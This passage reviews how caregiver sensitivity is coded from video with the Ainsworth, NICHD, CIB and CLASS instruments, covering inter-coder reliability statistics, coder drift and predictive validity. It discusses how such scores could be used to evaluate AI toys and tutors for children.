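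Whether a programme appears to work can depend on the scale used. *Impacts of the Early Collaborative Intervention on mother-preterm infant interaction* (Sahlén Helmer, Birberg Thornberg and colleagues, 2026) tested a programme that coached parents of premature babies to read and answer their babies' cues. One coder, who didn't know which families had taken part, scored videos of 87 mothers bathing their babies on both Ainsworth's scales and Biringen's. Mothers who had completed the programme scored higher on Ainsworth's availability (7.30 against 6.29) and acceptance (8.00 against 7.22) and on Biringen's non-hostility (6.60 against 6.12). Neither sensitivity scale showed a significant difference, even though these scales measure the skills the programme taught. Because the study compared ten scales, one or two of the differences may be due to chance.

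Coding Interactive Behavior, by Ruth Feldman, takes the opposite approach to Ainsworth's single judgement. The version that Kemmis-Riggs and colleagues used has 45 codes, each rated from 1 to 5, and they applied it to five minutes of free play. Researchers combine the codes into composites for the parent, the child and the pair. In this study, parental sensitivity combined ten codes:

- acknowledging the child
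- elaborating on what the child does
- gaze and joint attention
- positive affect
- a suitable tone of voice
- a suitable range of emotion
- resourcefulness
- praise
- affectionate touch
- supportive presence

The intrusiveness composite combined codes for forcing, overriding, anxiety and parent-led interaction. Another composite, dyadic reciprocity, described how smoothly parent and child adapted to each other. *Parent–child interactive behavior in a German sample of parents* explains that acknowledging the child is part of sensitivity at every age and in every culture, but some other codes belong to a composite only in certain cultures or at certain ages.

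The NICHD scales are named after the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development, which ran a large study of childcare. Mesman and Emmen reviewed eight instruments and consider the NICHD version for children up to two the closest to Ainsworth's. The scales score sensitivity to distress separately from sensitivity at other times. *Psychometric Properties of the Parent-Infant Caregiving Touch Scale* describes the first as responding to cries and fretting in a consistent, timely and appropriate way, and the second as responding in a well-paced way to the baby's social gestures and expressions. Coders judge the first largely by whether the baby is soothed, and the second largely by whether the baby is contented and engaged. Separate scores would be useful for a chatbot that is good company on an ordinary day but handles a crisis badly, because an average over all its conversations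 could hide the failure. Other NICHD scales cover intrusiveness, detachment, stimulation of development, positive and negative regard, and flatness of affect.

The Classroom Assessment Scoring System, or CLASS, is for teachers. It has ten dimensions in three domains, each scored from 1 to 7.

| Domain | Dimensions |
| --- | --- |
| Emotional support | Positive climate, negative climate, teacher sensitivity, regard for student perspectives |
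| Classroom organization | Behavior management, productivity, instructional learning formats |
| Instructional support | Concept development, quality of feedback, language modeling |

A CLASS observer usually scores four to seven observations in a classroom and averages them. Fong and colleagues' observations lasted 15 to 20 minutes each. Unlike the other three instruments, CLASS describes what a teacher offers a whole class, so a good score doesn't show that any particular child got much of it. CLASS is especially useful for evaluating a tutor because it scores emotional support separately from instructional support. The human raters in Fong and colleagues' study gave an average of 5.5 for emotional support but only 2.9 for instructional support, and 2.4 for concept development. The classrooms were pleasant, but teachers seldom pushed children's thinking further. On negative climate, 63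 of the 71 observations analyzed got the best possible score, so researchers can use that dimension to tell almost none of the classrooms apart.

### What sensitivity is not

Researchers often use "responsiveness" to mean sensitivity, but in its narrow sense it means only that the adult reacts. Ainsworth's availability scale measures something close to this.

Warmth is affection and good humour. It tends to accompany sensitivity, but not reliably. Mesman and Emmen cite studies in which the correlation between the two ranged from 0.12 to 0.49, while in another study overall sensitivity had correlations of 0.56 to 0.77 with its own four steps. In an earlier study in Uganda, Ainsworth found all but two of the mothers warm, so warmth could hardly explain why their babies differed. Heinisch and colleagues compared 16 mothers who had depression alone with 27 healthy mothers. The depressed mothers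 responded less often, less promptly and less appropriately, but they did not differ significantly in how much positive or negative feeling they showed. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest difference in warmth.

Mesman and Emmen also describe parents who are both very warm and very insensitive. These parents tickle, poke and joke with great energy and real enjoyment, and don't notice that the child isn't enjoying it. An instrument that counts warmth towards sensitivity will give them too high a score, though not a top one, so Mesman and Emmen recommend rating warmth and sensitivity separately.

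Intrusiveness means overriding what the child is doing or directing the child's activity to suit the adult's agenda. It is more than a lack of sensitivity, since a mother who ignores her baby is insensitive without being intrusive.

Scaffolding is help that lets a child do something slightly beyond what he could manage alone, and it should shrink as he improves. To give the right level of help, the adult must be sensitive to the child and know something about the task. The amount of help is a poor guide to its quality. *Do Helpful Mothers Help?*, a study of mothers teaching infants, therefore recorded teaching time separately from how well each mother adjusted to her baby's signals.

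Synchrony is how well an adult and child coordinate their turns and moods, so a coder has to watch both partners. Nivison, Fearon and colleagues (2026), in *Annual Research Review*, describe a 1997 study in which experts sorted 40 cards, each describing a measure of parenting, into groups of similar ideas. The groups included synchrony, mutuality, positive attitude, emotional support and stimulation.

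### Why more responding is not always better

In Ainsworth's account, responding more does not always make an adult more sensitive. A sensitive mother puts her baby down when he wants to explore, and after a good exchange he is often happy to entertain himself for a while. She also slows a game down when he shows signs of too much excitement, even if he seems to be asking for more. An adult who answers every sound with a new question or game may score perfectly on a count of responses while leaving the child no time to think or play.

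Heinisch and colleagues cite evidence that mothers with anxiety disorders can behave in an overactive and exaggerated way towards their babies. An AI toy could easily do the same, because it can reply to everything it hears without tiring. A useful score must therefore be able to fall when an adult or toy does too much.

### A worked example

Suppose a five-year-old girl is doing a farmyard puzzle with her uncle. She presses a piece against the wrong gap and says it won't go. He looks over and asks what she can see on the piece. She finds a tail, moves the piece to the cow and fits it in. Then she says that cows can't see their own tails. He asks why not, and she twists round to try to see her own back. A minute later she rubs her eyes and pushes the tray towards him. He asks if she has had enough, she nods, and they leave the rest for tomorrow.

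In a second version, the uncle is more affectionate. When the girl says the piece won't fit, he hugs her, tells her how clever she is, takes the piece out of her hand and puts it in place. When she makes the remark about cows, he laughs, says he loves doing puzzles with her and asks where the pig goes. When she pushes the tray away, he calls her a superstar, slides it back and hands her another piece.

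The scores below are illustrative. A trained coder would want to see much more than a couple of minutes, and CLASS observers score whole classrooms.

| Measure | First version | Warmer version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth (1 to 5) | 3 | 5 |
| Sensitivity (1 to 5) | 5 | 2 |
| Intrusiveness (1 to 5, lower is better) | 1 | 4 |
| Quality of feedback (1 to 7) | 6 | 2 |
| Signals answered within three seconds | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
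| Signals answered fittingly | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Sensitivity falls because the second uncle misreads all three of the girl's signals. She wanted to make the piece fit, then to talk about cows, then to stop. Intrusiveness rises because he takes over the puzzle and overrides her attempt to finish. Quality of feedback, the CLASS dimension for how far a teacher's responses extend a child's learning, falls because his praise doesn't help her place the next piece, whereas the first uncle's question gave her a method she could use again. A count of prompt responses would be the same for both uncles.

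A composite can hide most of the change too. Suppose the uncle is scored on the ten codes for parental sensitivity that Kemmis-Riggs and colleagues used. In the first version, he gets 3 for positive affect, praise and affectionate touch, 5 for acknowledging, elaborating and resourcefulness, and 4 for the remaining four, so his average is 4.0. In the warmer version, the first three scores rise to 5, the next three fall to 2 and the rest stay the same, so his average is 3.7. The intrusiveness composite would rise sharply, so a researcher who reported both composites would still catch the problem, but a developer who looked only at the sensitivity composite would see almost no difference between the two uncles.

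## Reliability: whether trained coders agree

Two trained coders might watch the farmyard puzzle and give the uncle different scores, and a developer would not know which to believe. Reliability is the degree to which scores stay the same when something that shouldn't affect them changes, such as the coder, the day of the recording or the activity recorded. Researchers check agreement between coders far more often than the other kinds of reliability. They usually report it with one statistic, but there are several to choose from, and the same pair of coders can have excellent agreement by one and very poor agreement by another.

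### Four statistics

The simplest measure is agreement within one point, the share of recordings on which two coders' scores differ by at most one point. It doesn't correct for chance. If both coders give almost every recording a 5 or a 6, they will nearly always agree within one point, even if they choose between the two scores at random.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. It counts exact matches and compares them with the number to expect by chance:

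κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of recordings on which the coders match, and p_e is the share on which they would match if each coder kept the same mix of scores but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Reliability Analysis of Observation-Based Exposure Assessment Tools for the Upper Extremities*, a review of methods for observing strain on workers' arms and hands, notes that kappa treats all mismatches equally, so scores of 5 and 6 lower it as much as scores of 1 and 7.

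Kappa is most informative when a behaviour is rare. Suppose two coders check 100 of a toy's replies for interruptions. Each finds five, but only one reply is on both lists. They agree on 92 of the 100 replies, yet kappa is only 0.16, because 91 of those 92 are replies in which neither coder found an interruption. Kappa also tends to be lower for rare behaviours even when the coders are just as careful, so some researchers apply a correction. *Diagnostic Performances of an Occupational Burnout Detection Method Designed for Healthcare Professionals* uses one. A developer looking for a rare but serious fault should see the uncorrected kappa as well.

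Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses:

κ_w = 1 − (average weighted disagreement observed) / (average weighted disagreement expected by chance)

Quadratic weights count each disagreement as the square of its size. On a seven-point scale, a one-point gap counts as 1 and a six-point gap as 36. The measured agreement therefore depends on the weights the researcher chose, and with quadratic weights, small disagreements barely lower it.

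The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between recordings:

ICC = V_recordings / (V_recordings + V_error)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) has several forms. One version counts a coder's constant strictness as error, while another ignores it, so two coders can have a perfect ICC even if one always scores a point below the other. Researchers can also report the reliability of one coder's scores or of the average of several coders' scores, and the figure for the average is higher. *A psychometric evaluation of the NICHD Parent-Infant Interaction Scales* uses a common set of labels, in which an ICC below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 is good and above 0.9 is excellent.

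An ICC also depends on how varied the recordings are. *Beyond “Doing Better”*, a study of rating scales for cats' well-being, distinguishes whether observers give the same value from whether they can tell subjects apart, and uses the ICC to measure the latter. Subjects are easier to tell apart when they differ more.

### How pooling inflates agreement

Suppose two coders score ten recordings on one dimension of a seven-point scale.

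| Recording | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coder A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Coder B | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The two coders' scores are always within one point of each other and match exactly on five of the ten recordings. But coder A gave a 5 to half the recordings and coder B gave a 5 to six of them, so they would be expected to match on 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5 of the recordings by chance. Kappa is therefore zero. The correlation is also zero, so coder A's score for a recording doesn't help predict coder B's.

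Suppose the coders also score a second dimension, on which every score is three points lower, and a researcher pools all twenty pairs of scores.

| Statistic | One dimension | Both dimensions pooled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement within one point | 100% | 100% |
| Exact agreement | 50% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.33 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0 | 0.90 |
| Correlation | 0 | 0.90 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0 | 0.90 |

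The coders are no better at telling one recording from another. The average squared gap between their scores is still 0.5, but the gap expected by chance has risen from 0.5 to 5, because random pairs now often match a 6 with a 2. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.90. The coders agree only that the first dimension gets fives and sixes and the second gets twos and threes.

The gap in the example is realistic, since average CLASS scores for emotional and instructional support in the Hong Kong kindergartens differed by 2.6 points. Reports of coder agreement on such an instrument should give a separate figure for each dimension.

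An overall figure can also hide weak agreement about one group of people. In *One and one makes three* (Ismair, Dinzinger and colleagues, 2025), coders rated interviews with 40 couples for how well each parent reflected on the thoughts and feelings behind their child's behaviour. The ICC was 0.86 overall, but 0.92 for mothers and only 0.62 for fathers.

### One manual, two levels of agreement

*A psychometric evaluation of the NICHD Parent-Infant Interaction Scales* shows how far agreement can vary within a single project. The study covered 275 parents and their babies, who were 21 weeks old on average. The parents were patients of specialist perinatal mental health services in England and had joined a trial of a parenting programme. Six coders first reached an adequate standard against an expert on training videos. They then scored one video a month as a check, with ICCs of 0.96 for sensitivity,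 0.97 for intrusiveness and 0.96 for positive regard.

The manual is for babies aged 3 to 15 months, but these services also see newborns. The researchers therefore had three raters score 38 babies picked at random from the 76 who were under three months old. The table gives some of the results across all three tasks. The middle column has the published ICCs for the average of three raters, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The last column has the reliability of a single rater, calculated with the standard formula r/(3 − 2r), where r is the published ICC.

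| Scale | Average of three raters | One rater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity to distress | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.96) | 0.82 |
| Global sensitivity | 0.81 (0.48 to 0.92) | 0.59 |
| Positive regard | 0.80 (0.60 to 0.90) | 0.57 |
| Mutuality between parent and baby | 0.50 (0.05 to 0.74) | 0.25 |
| Intrusiveness | 0.48 (0.12 to 0.71) | 0.24 |
| Baby's positive mood | 0.39 (0.02 to 0.66) | 0.18 |

Reliability on the other scales for the babies was between 0.60 and 0.70. The researchers conclude that the global sensitivity scale is reliable enough to use at this age and that the manual needs more guidance on intrusiveness. However, their conclusion about sensitivity applies to the average of three raters' scores. A clinic or company that pays for one rater per recording would get a reliability nearer 0.59.

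Sleepy babies seem to have caused much of the trouble. A parent who keeps trying to rouse a drowsy newborn may look intrusive to one coder and reasonable to another. Agreement on intrusiveness was lowest in the last task, at 0.29. Some scales also rate behaviour that newborns don't yet show, such as laughter. In each task, the expert rater was unable to score 13 to 24 per cent of the babies on mutuality and most of the infant scales.

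The high figure for sensitivity to distress, 0.93, also needs some caution. About half the babies showed no distress in any given task, so coders had nothing to score for them. The researchers entered "could not code" as a number and included it in the calculation. Part of the 0.93 may therefore be agreement that a baby didn't cry, which is much easier to judge than how well a parent soothed one who did.

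The difference in intrusiveness, which got 0.97 in the monthly checks and 0.48 here, is harder to explain. The monthly videos may have included older babies or more obvious contrasts between parents, and the researchers don't say which form of the ICC they used for those checks. Age probably explains much of the difference. *Identifying vulnerable mother-infant dyads* (Sharp, Vitoratou and colleagues, 2024) used the same scales with 250 babies aged six to eight months, and every scale had an ICC of at least 0.83 against an expert rater.

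Coders can also agree about intrusiveness when they use a different manual with older babies. Klein, Ferrario and colleagues (2025), in *Mother–Infant Relational Quality Following a NICU Stay*, applied four codes from Coding Interactive Behavior to 44 mothers playing with their one-year-olds. Single-rater ICCs ranged from 0.89 to 0.93, with 0.90 for overriding the child. This is encouraging for the proposal, which needs coders to recognize intrusiveness. But these figures come from only the 34 per cent of recordings, about 15 videos, that both coders rated.

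### Situations and occasions

Even coders who agree perfectly can score only what was recorded, so the choice of activity to film can affect which links a study finds. In the NICHD study, parents with worse mental health symptoms scored slightly lower for sensitivity while sharing a book (a correlation of −0.19) or changing the baby's clothes (−0.17), but not during free play (−0.05). Lower sensitivity was associated with more social and emotional problems in the child only when coders scored the clothing change.

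The task may not be the whole reason. The clothing change always came last, when parents and babies may have been tired, and the coders didn't score the three tasks independently. The researchers also ran many tests without a strict correction, and correlations this weak can easily differ by chance.

*Attachment and maternal sensitivity are related to infants' monitoring* allows a comparison between the two sources of error. Its researchers scored mothers on Ainsworth's sensitivity scale during three five-minute situations, which were a break for refreshments, a questionnaire that the mother filled in while the baby had no toys, and free play. Two coders agreed fairly well on the mothers' average scores, with a single-rater ICC of 0.80. The three situations were less consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.68. Alpha describes the average of all three, and the conversion used in the table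 above puts the reliability of a single situation at only about 0.41, so a mother's score in one situation is a weak guide to how she would compare with other mothers in another.

Generalizability theory deals with such errors together. *Increasing dependability of caregiver implementation fidelity estimates in early intervention* explains that the theory splits the variation in scores into real differences between people and errors from each source, such as the setting. Researchers can then work out how many observations of each kind they need.

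Suppose 50 per cent of the variation in scores comes from real differences between adult–child pairs, 30 per cent from the situation and 20 per cent from coding error. One coder scoring one recording of each pair gives a reliability of 0.50. With money for three codings per pair, a team could have three coders score the same recording, which gives 50/(50 + 30 + 20/3), or 0.58. Or it could record each pair in three situations and give each recording to a different coder, which gives 50/(50 + 30/3 + 20/3), or 0.75. The second plan is better, but it produces no figure for agreement between coders, which journals usually expect.

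Mothers' sensitivity seems fairly consistent over longer periods. *On the Broader Significance of Maternal Sensitivity* followed families through four developmental stages and found that 78 per cent of the variation in sensitivity scores was between mothers and 22 per cent was within the same mother over time. A chatbot may not be as stable, because its developer can replace the underlying model overnight. The developer would have to repeat the evaluation after each major update.

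### What reviews of the instruments found

Gridley, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Psychometric Properties of Parent–Child (0–5 years) Interaction Outcome Measures*, asked whether the instruments researchers use to test parenting programmes are good enough. From 279 reports of randomized trials, they identified the 14 observational measures of parent–child interaction that had appeared in at least three trials. They then searched for studies of how well those measures work and found 17 papers that met their criteria, covering only five of the 14 measures.

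The Emotional Availability Scales had moderately good evidence that coders agree, but the evidence on whether scores repeat from one occasion to another was negative. Agreement between observers was inadequate for the Attachment Q-Sort, a card-sorting measure of the child's behaviour. Two versions of a checklist for the home environment had no usable evidence on agreement. The Communication and Symbolic Behavior Scales, which measure young children's communication, had the best results, with moderately good evidence for both agreement and stability over four months.

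None of the 17 papers tested whether a measure detects when an interaction improves. Trials depend on this, and so would a developer comparing this month's version of a tutor with last month's. Gridley and colleagues concluded that they could not confidently recommend any of the five measures over the others. Their standards came from medicine and may be strict for observational work, as they acknowledge, and they left out studies in other languages. Their conclusion mostly reflects missing evidence rather than evidence that the measures fail.

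A later review, *Assessing the parent–infant relationship* (Shone, Gregg and Wittkowski, 2025), was no more reassuring. It examined 25 measures that clinicians can use with children under two. Twenty had published figures for reliability, and only seven of those met the usual threshold of 0.70. The seven included Coding Interactive Behavior, the Emotional Availability Scales and the Attachment Q-Sort. The Q-Sort was the one that had failed on agreement in the earlier review, and its result in this one came from a single study, whose methods for testing reliability Shone and colleagues rated as inadequate. They found only one study of any kind for 19 of the 25 measures.

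### Drift and the cost of training

Coders who agree at the start of a project may not agree at the end. Coder drift is a gradual change in how someone applies a manual, and the person drifting usually can't tell. In *Good role models?*, observers coded videos of parents brushing their teeth. Every observer had reached an ICC of at least 0.9 in training, but when colleagues later coded ten random videos a second time, the results clearly showed that the observer responsible for brushing movements had drifted.

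Coders' scoring can drift quickly, but good procedures may prevent this. *Assessing the inter- & intra-reliability of a customised volleyball performance analysis system* cites a study of athletes' behaviour in which coding shifted after one week and again after four, but reports hardly any change over nine months in its own study. *Reliability and Validity Assessment of the Observation of Human-Animal Interaction for Research* checked for drift by having coders score 30 videos twice, two weeks apart.

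Comparing coders with one another, as the NICHD study did monthly, will catch one coder whose scoring drifts but may miss a whole team drifting together. Regular meetings could encourage shared drift if coders settle hard cases in the same new way. A team can guard against it by slipping in old recordings with agreed scores among the new ones.

Training coders takes time and money. Shone and colleagues found courses lasting from four hours to nine days, with published prices from £450 to $2,500. For one measure, the Manchester Assessment of Caregiver–Infant Interaction, coders need 75 to 85 hours of training and practice to qualify. *Does Being In-Person Matter?* describes a project with 37 coders, mostly undergraduates, who joined in successive groups. Each had at least 20 hours of training and then 20 to 30 hours of practice, so preparing them took roughly 1,500 hours or more in total.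 The pass mark was an ICC above 0.60.

Scoring only a sample of the recordings twice saves work but lets errors through. In *A healthy start*, trained students scored 30 per cent of the early recordings twice, and a senior observer stepped in whenever two scores differed by two points. The procedure is sensible, but it could not catch a two-point error in the other 70 per cent, which were scored only once.

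### From a research team to millions of conversations

A certificate or a published ICC shows how well particular coders agreed when they applied a manual to particular recordings. Agreement may be different on a company's conversations, even if the company hires the same coders.

One reason is that conversations with a single AI system may differ from each other much less than mothers do. Suppose the real differences between recordings in a research study have a variance of 1 and the coders' errors have a variance of 0.25, so the ICC is 0.80. If the company's conversations have only a quarter of that real variance, the ICC falls to 0.50, even though the coders are just as accurate. The company could raise the ICC by testing its coders on a mixture of excellent and terrible conversations, but this would repeat the pooling error. It needs to know whether the coders can tell apart the versions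 it is choosing between.

Averaging scores over many conversations reduces random error. If a coder's random error is typically about one point, the error in an average over 10,000 conversations is about a hundredth of a point, provided that the errors are independent. Even modest reliability is then tolerable for comparing two systems. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the scores share. If coders become 0.2 points stricter between March and June, a version scored in June will look 0.2 points worse than an equally good one scored in March, however many conversations are scored. A developer can avoid this by mixing recordings from both versions and hiding from the coders which is which.

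Having people code every conversation is impractical. Sharp and colleagues' raters took 30 to 45 minutes to apply the full NICHD scales to a seven-minute clip, scoring it at three points. At half an hour each, a million such clips would take 500,000 hours, or a year's work for about 280 people. Two coders could each score 100 recordings of each of two versions in about 200 hours combined.

But a sample of that size would reveal little about rare failures or small groups of users, such as children with a speech impairment. As with the newborns, coders might agree well on most conversations but poorly on unusual ones, and this would barely change the overall ICC.

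Agreement also cannot reveal an error that all the coders make. Coders taught by the same trainer may all mistake a toy's cheerful tone for sensitivity, and training together more thoroughly will make their wrong scores match more closely.

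## Validity: what the coded scores predict

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of a particular quality, such as sensitivity. If coders all mistake a toy's cheerful tone for sensitivity, their scores may be reliable but won't be valid.

Evidence of validity can be of four kinds. Content evidence concerns whether the manual's descriptions cover sensitivity and nothing else. Convergent evidence shows that the scores agree with other measures of the same quality. Predictive evidence shows that children in higher-scoring pairs do better later. Causal evidence shows that changing an interaction so that it scores higher helps the child do better.

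A clinic can use predictive evidence to find families who may need help, but a toy developer needs causal evidence, because training a toy or choosing between versions of it changes the interaction the child gets. Suppose that sensitive parents also tend to own more books, and that the books alone improve children's vocabulary. Coded sensitivity would still predict vocabulary, but training a toy to be sensitive would not improve it.

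### What goes into the score

Content evidence shows a developer what a system would learn to do more of. In *A systematic review of observational and report‐based measures of caregiver sensitivity*, Retiz, Fourment and colleagues (2026) examined the 14 observational instruments used most since late 2012. They found that only three define sensitivity as Ainsworth did. The others add varying amounts of warmth, as most of the instruments in Mesman and Emmen's earlier review did.

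Adding things like warmth and intrusiveness to a sensitivity score doesn't seem to improve its prediction of attachment. O’Neill, Badovinac and colleagues (2021), in *The longitudinal and concurrent relationship between caregiver sensitivity and preschool attachment*, combined results from 21 samples with 3,847 participants. On single sensitivity scales, caregivers of securely attached or well-organized preschoolers scored 0.46 to 0.59 of a standard deviation higher than other caregivers, compared with 0.34 to 0.49 on composites that included these additions. The researchers had expected the composites to show stronger links with attachment. The ranges overlap, so the results don't prove that a single scale is better, but they give a developer little reason to include warmth in a sensitivity score.

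Agreement between two instruments is also weak evidence that either will predict anything. The Parent-Infant Interaction Observation Scale agreed with an established measure of sensitivity, so specialist mental health teams in the UK began training staff to use it before anyone had tested whether it predicted how children turned out. When Sharp and colleagues tested this, the scale was hardly better than chance at predicting which babies would be securely attached at 14 months, though it predicted behaviour problems at age two fairly well.

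### How strongly sensitivity predicts

The broadest summary is an umbrella review by Nivison and colleagues, which combines the results of existing meta-analyses. They identified 17 meta-analyses on sensitive caregiving and related qualities. After removing studies that appeared more than once, they pooled the ten that dealt with sensitivity itself and had usable data. To measure attachment, the outcome Ainsworth cared about most, researchers often watch how a baby reacts when the parent leaves the room and comes back.

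The last two columns below restate each correlation r. The first gives r², the share of the variation in the outcome that goes with variation in sensitivity. The second gives the chance that a child whose caregiver is above the median for sensitivity is also above the median on the outcome. If both measures follow a normal distribution, this chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

| Outcome | Studies | Correlation (95% interval) | Shared variation | Chance of being above the median |
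| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attachment security | 253 | 0.25 (0.23 to 0.28) | 6% | 58% |
| Language | 54 | 0.26 (0.21 to 0.30) | 7% | 58% |
| Cognition | 31 | 0.23 (0.17 to 0.29) | 5% | 57% |
| Social and emotional problems | 135 | −0.07 (−0.10 to −0.04) | 0.5% | 48% |

Researchers in this field call a correlation of 0.25 moderate. At that level, a child whose caregiver is in the more sensitive half has a 58 per cent chance of being in the more secure half, compared with 50 per cent if we knew nothing about the caregiver. The score is almost no use for predicting social and emotional problems in an individual child.

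The links with attachment, language and cognition were about as strong in studies that followed children over time as in studies that measured everything at once. But about 80 per cent of the variation in results between studies was not due to sampling error, so the average may not apply to any particular group of families. Nivison and colleagues also found some signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished, though their two methods gave different results about which outcomes this affected.

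*Maternal and paternal sensitivity* (2024), a meta-analysis of 174 studies with 22,914 pairs, also found a correlation of 0.25 between sensitivity and attachment security. The umbrella review includes this meta-analysis, so the result is not independent confirmation. Sensitivity predicted attachment to fathers (0.21) about as well as attachment to mothers (0.26), although only 22 of the studies covered fathers. This is mildly encouraging for the proposal because it suggests that the link doesn't depend on something peculiar to mothers.

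The same meta-analysis found stronger links for mothers in studies with longer observations and more reliable coding. Noise in the scores probably hides part of the relationship. If the sensitivity score has a reliability of 0.6 and the attachment measure 0.7, a true correlation of 0.39 will appear as 0.39 × √(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.25. The true correlation may matter for theory, but a developer would act on the noisy score, so 0.25 is the relevant figure unless the company pays for more reliable scoring.

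Nivison and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak link with social and emotional problems. One is that researchers usually film calm play or a shared book, which shows how a parent supports learning but not how the parent handles an angry or frightened child. Another is that parents can more easily see how to help a child with a puzzle than how to help one who is being aggressive. Sensitivity may also affect behaviour indirectly, by improving the language that the child later uses to manage feelings and ask for help. If the first explanation is right, scores from more stressful situations would predict these problems better, and a developer concerned about children's emotional wellbeing should score interactions in those situations.

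Warmth predicts language less well than sensitivity does. Nivison and colleagues report a meta-analysis that found correlations of 0.16 for warmth and 0.27 for sensitive responding, a statistically significant difference. Other reviews give higher figures for warmth, such as 0.33 between a mother's warmth and a child's psychological adjustment. But in those studies the same person reported both, which tends to inflate the correlation.

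### Short recordings and single families

Sharp and colleagues also tested how much film raters need to watch, and they recommend five minutes. Raters watched 250 mothers playing with their babies and scored them after three, five and seven minutes. A short composite of three NICHD scales combined sensitivity and positive regard, with intrusiveness lowering the score. Five-minute scores on this composite matched seven-minute scores closely (an ICC of 0.94), while three-minute scores matched them less well (0.84).

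This recommendation calls for some caution, because the same rater gave all three scores and built each on the one before. Close agreement between the scores at minutes five and seven also doesn't show that either would match a score from an afternoon at home, and the meta-analysis above found that longer observation predicts attachment better.

The scores predicted attachment at 14 months. Each extra point for sensitivity on the five-point scale was associated with 88 per cent higher odds of a secure attachment. But the scores were too weak for screening. Sharp and colleagues measured screening accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen child with a problem below a randomly chosen child without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the researchers wanted at least 0.7. The NICHD summary scores reached only 0.61 to 0.65 for attachment.

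The short composite did better with externalizing problems, such as aggression and defiance, where its AUC was 0.74. The published percentages imply that a cut-off of 10 points identified 8 of the 11 children with the worst problems at age two but wrongly flagged 70 of the other 208, so only about one in ten flagged children was in that group. The AUC is also uncertain because it depends on so few children and on parents' reports, and it fell to 0.66 after adjustment for the mother's age.

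### What CLASS scores predict

Teachers' scores predict children's outcomes less well than parents' scores do. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of a Measure of Staff/Child Interaction Quality* (Perlman, Falenchuk and colleagues, 2016) found 35 studies, all from the United States, that compared preschools' CLASS scores with children's outcomes. The review could combine data for 14 pairings of a CLASS domain with a particular test or rating, and only two of the correlations were statistically significant. Classroom organization had a correlation of 0.06 with a pencil-tapping test of self-control, and instructional support had a correlation of 0.09 with social skills.

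The analysis of instructional support and vocabulary found no significant link among 7,740 children, so a small sample can't explain that result. Emotional support didn't predict social skills either, though a link would seem most likely there. In studies that reported results with and without adjusting for other differences between children and classrooms, fewer associations were significant after the adjustment.

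Howard, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Quality of Adult–Child Interactions in the Context of ECEC*, looked beyond CLASS and the United States, collecting 870 associations between preschool interaction quality and children's outcomes from 90 studies. Most were not significant, even when the score and the outcome covered the same domain. Instructional support predicted academic and cognitive outcomes in 37 of 114 tests, and supportive relationships predicted social and emotional outcomes in 7 of 37, one of them in the wrong direction.

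Counting significant results is a crude method, because a study of a few hundred children will usually miss a correlation as small as 0.06. But if the scores predicted nothing, chance would make only about 5 per cent of the tests significant, and about half of those would be negative. Howard and colleagues found a much higher share of significant results, and nearly all were positive. Selective publication may explain some of the excess. The most plausible reading is that the links are real but very small.

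Li, Li and colleagues (2025) report more favourable results in *Within- and Cross-domain Associations between the Quality of Teacher-child Interaction*, a meta-analysis of 45 studies from China and elsewhere. They found significant links between instructional support and language, classroom organization and executive function (skills such as self-control and working memory), and emotional support and both language and maths. The links were stronger in Chinese samples and among families who were not poor, whereas nearly all the American studies that Perlman and colleagues reviewed had sampled disadvantaged children. But Li and colleagues found no link between emotional support and social development, making theirs the third review in which the emotional scores wholly or mostly failed to predict the outcomes they seem designed for.

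In the best-designed study, *Teacher Quality and Learning Outcomes in Kindergarten*, Araujo, Carneiro and colleagues (2016) assigned more than 24,000 children in Ecuador to teachers by a rule that was as good as random, so parents couldn't choose the better classrooms. They filmed every teacher for a full day and scored the films with CLASS. Being in a classroom one standard deviation better raised children's scores by 0.11 of a standard deviation in language, 0.11 in maths and 0.07 in executive function.

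These figures describe the total difference that a classroom made to test results, whatever the cause, and don't isolate the effect of a higher CLASS score. Araujo and colleagues found that teachers with higher CLASS scores had pupils with higher test scores. But the children were randomly assigned and the teachers' behaviour was not, so teachers who score well may also differ in other ways that help, such as knowing more maths.

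### Whether raising sensitivity helps children

Trials of parenting programmes provide evidence closer to what a developer needs. Researchers randomly assign some families to a programme that teaches parents to notice and respond to their child's signals, often by filming parent and child together and reviewing the film with the parent. They then compare these families with the rest. If the parents become more sensitive and the children also do better, neither genes nor family income can explain the difference between the groups.

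The standard summary is a 2003 meta-analysis of 70 studies by Bakermans-Kranenburg and colleagues. According to *Parenting interventions to support parent/child attachment and psychosocial adjustment*, a review of programmes for foster and adoptive families, the programmes in the meta-analysis raised parents' sensitivity by 0.33 of a standard deviation and children's attachment security by 0.20. A gain of 0.20 would move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. *Attachment-Based Parenting Interventions and Evidence of Changes in Toddler Attachment Patterns* describes an earlier meta-analysis of 12 studies with a similar gain in security, 0.17. In that meta-analysis, short, narrowly focused programmes did better than long ones that offered families broad support.

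Individual trials are less consistent. *Manualised Attachment-Based Interventions for Improving Caregiver-Infant Relationships* reports a German trial of a course called Secure Attachment Family Education. Afterwards, babies whose parents had taken the course were more likely to be securely attached to their fathers than babies in a comparison programme, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). There was no significant difference in attachment to mothers (p = 0.47).

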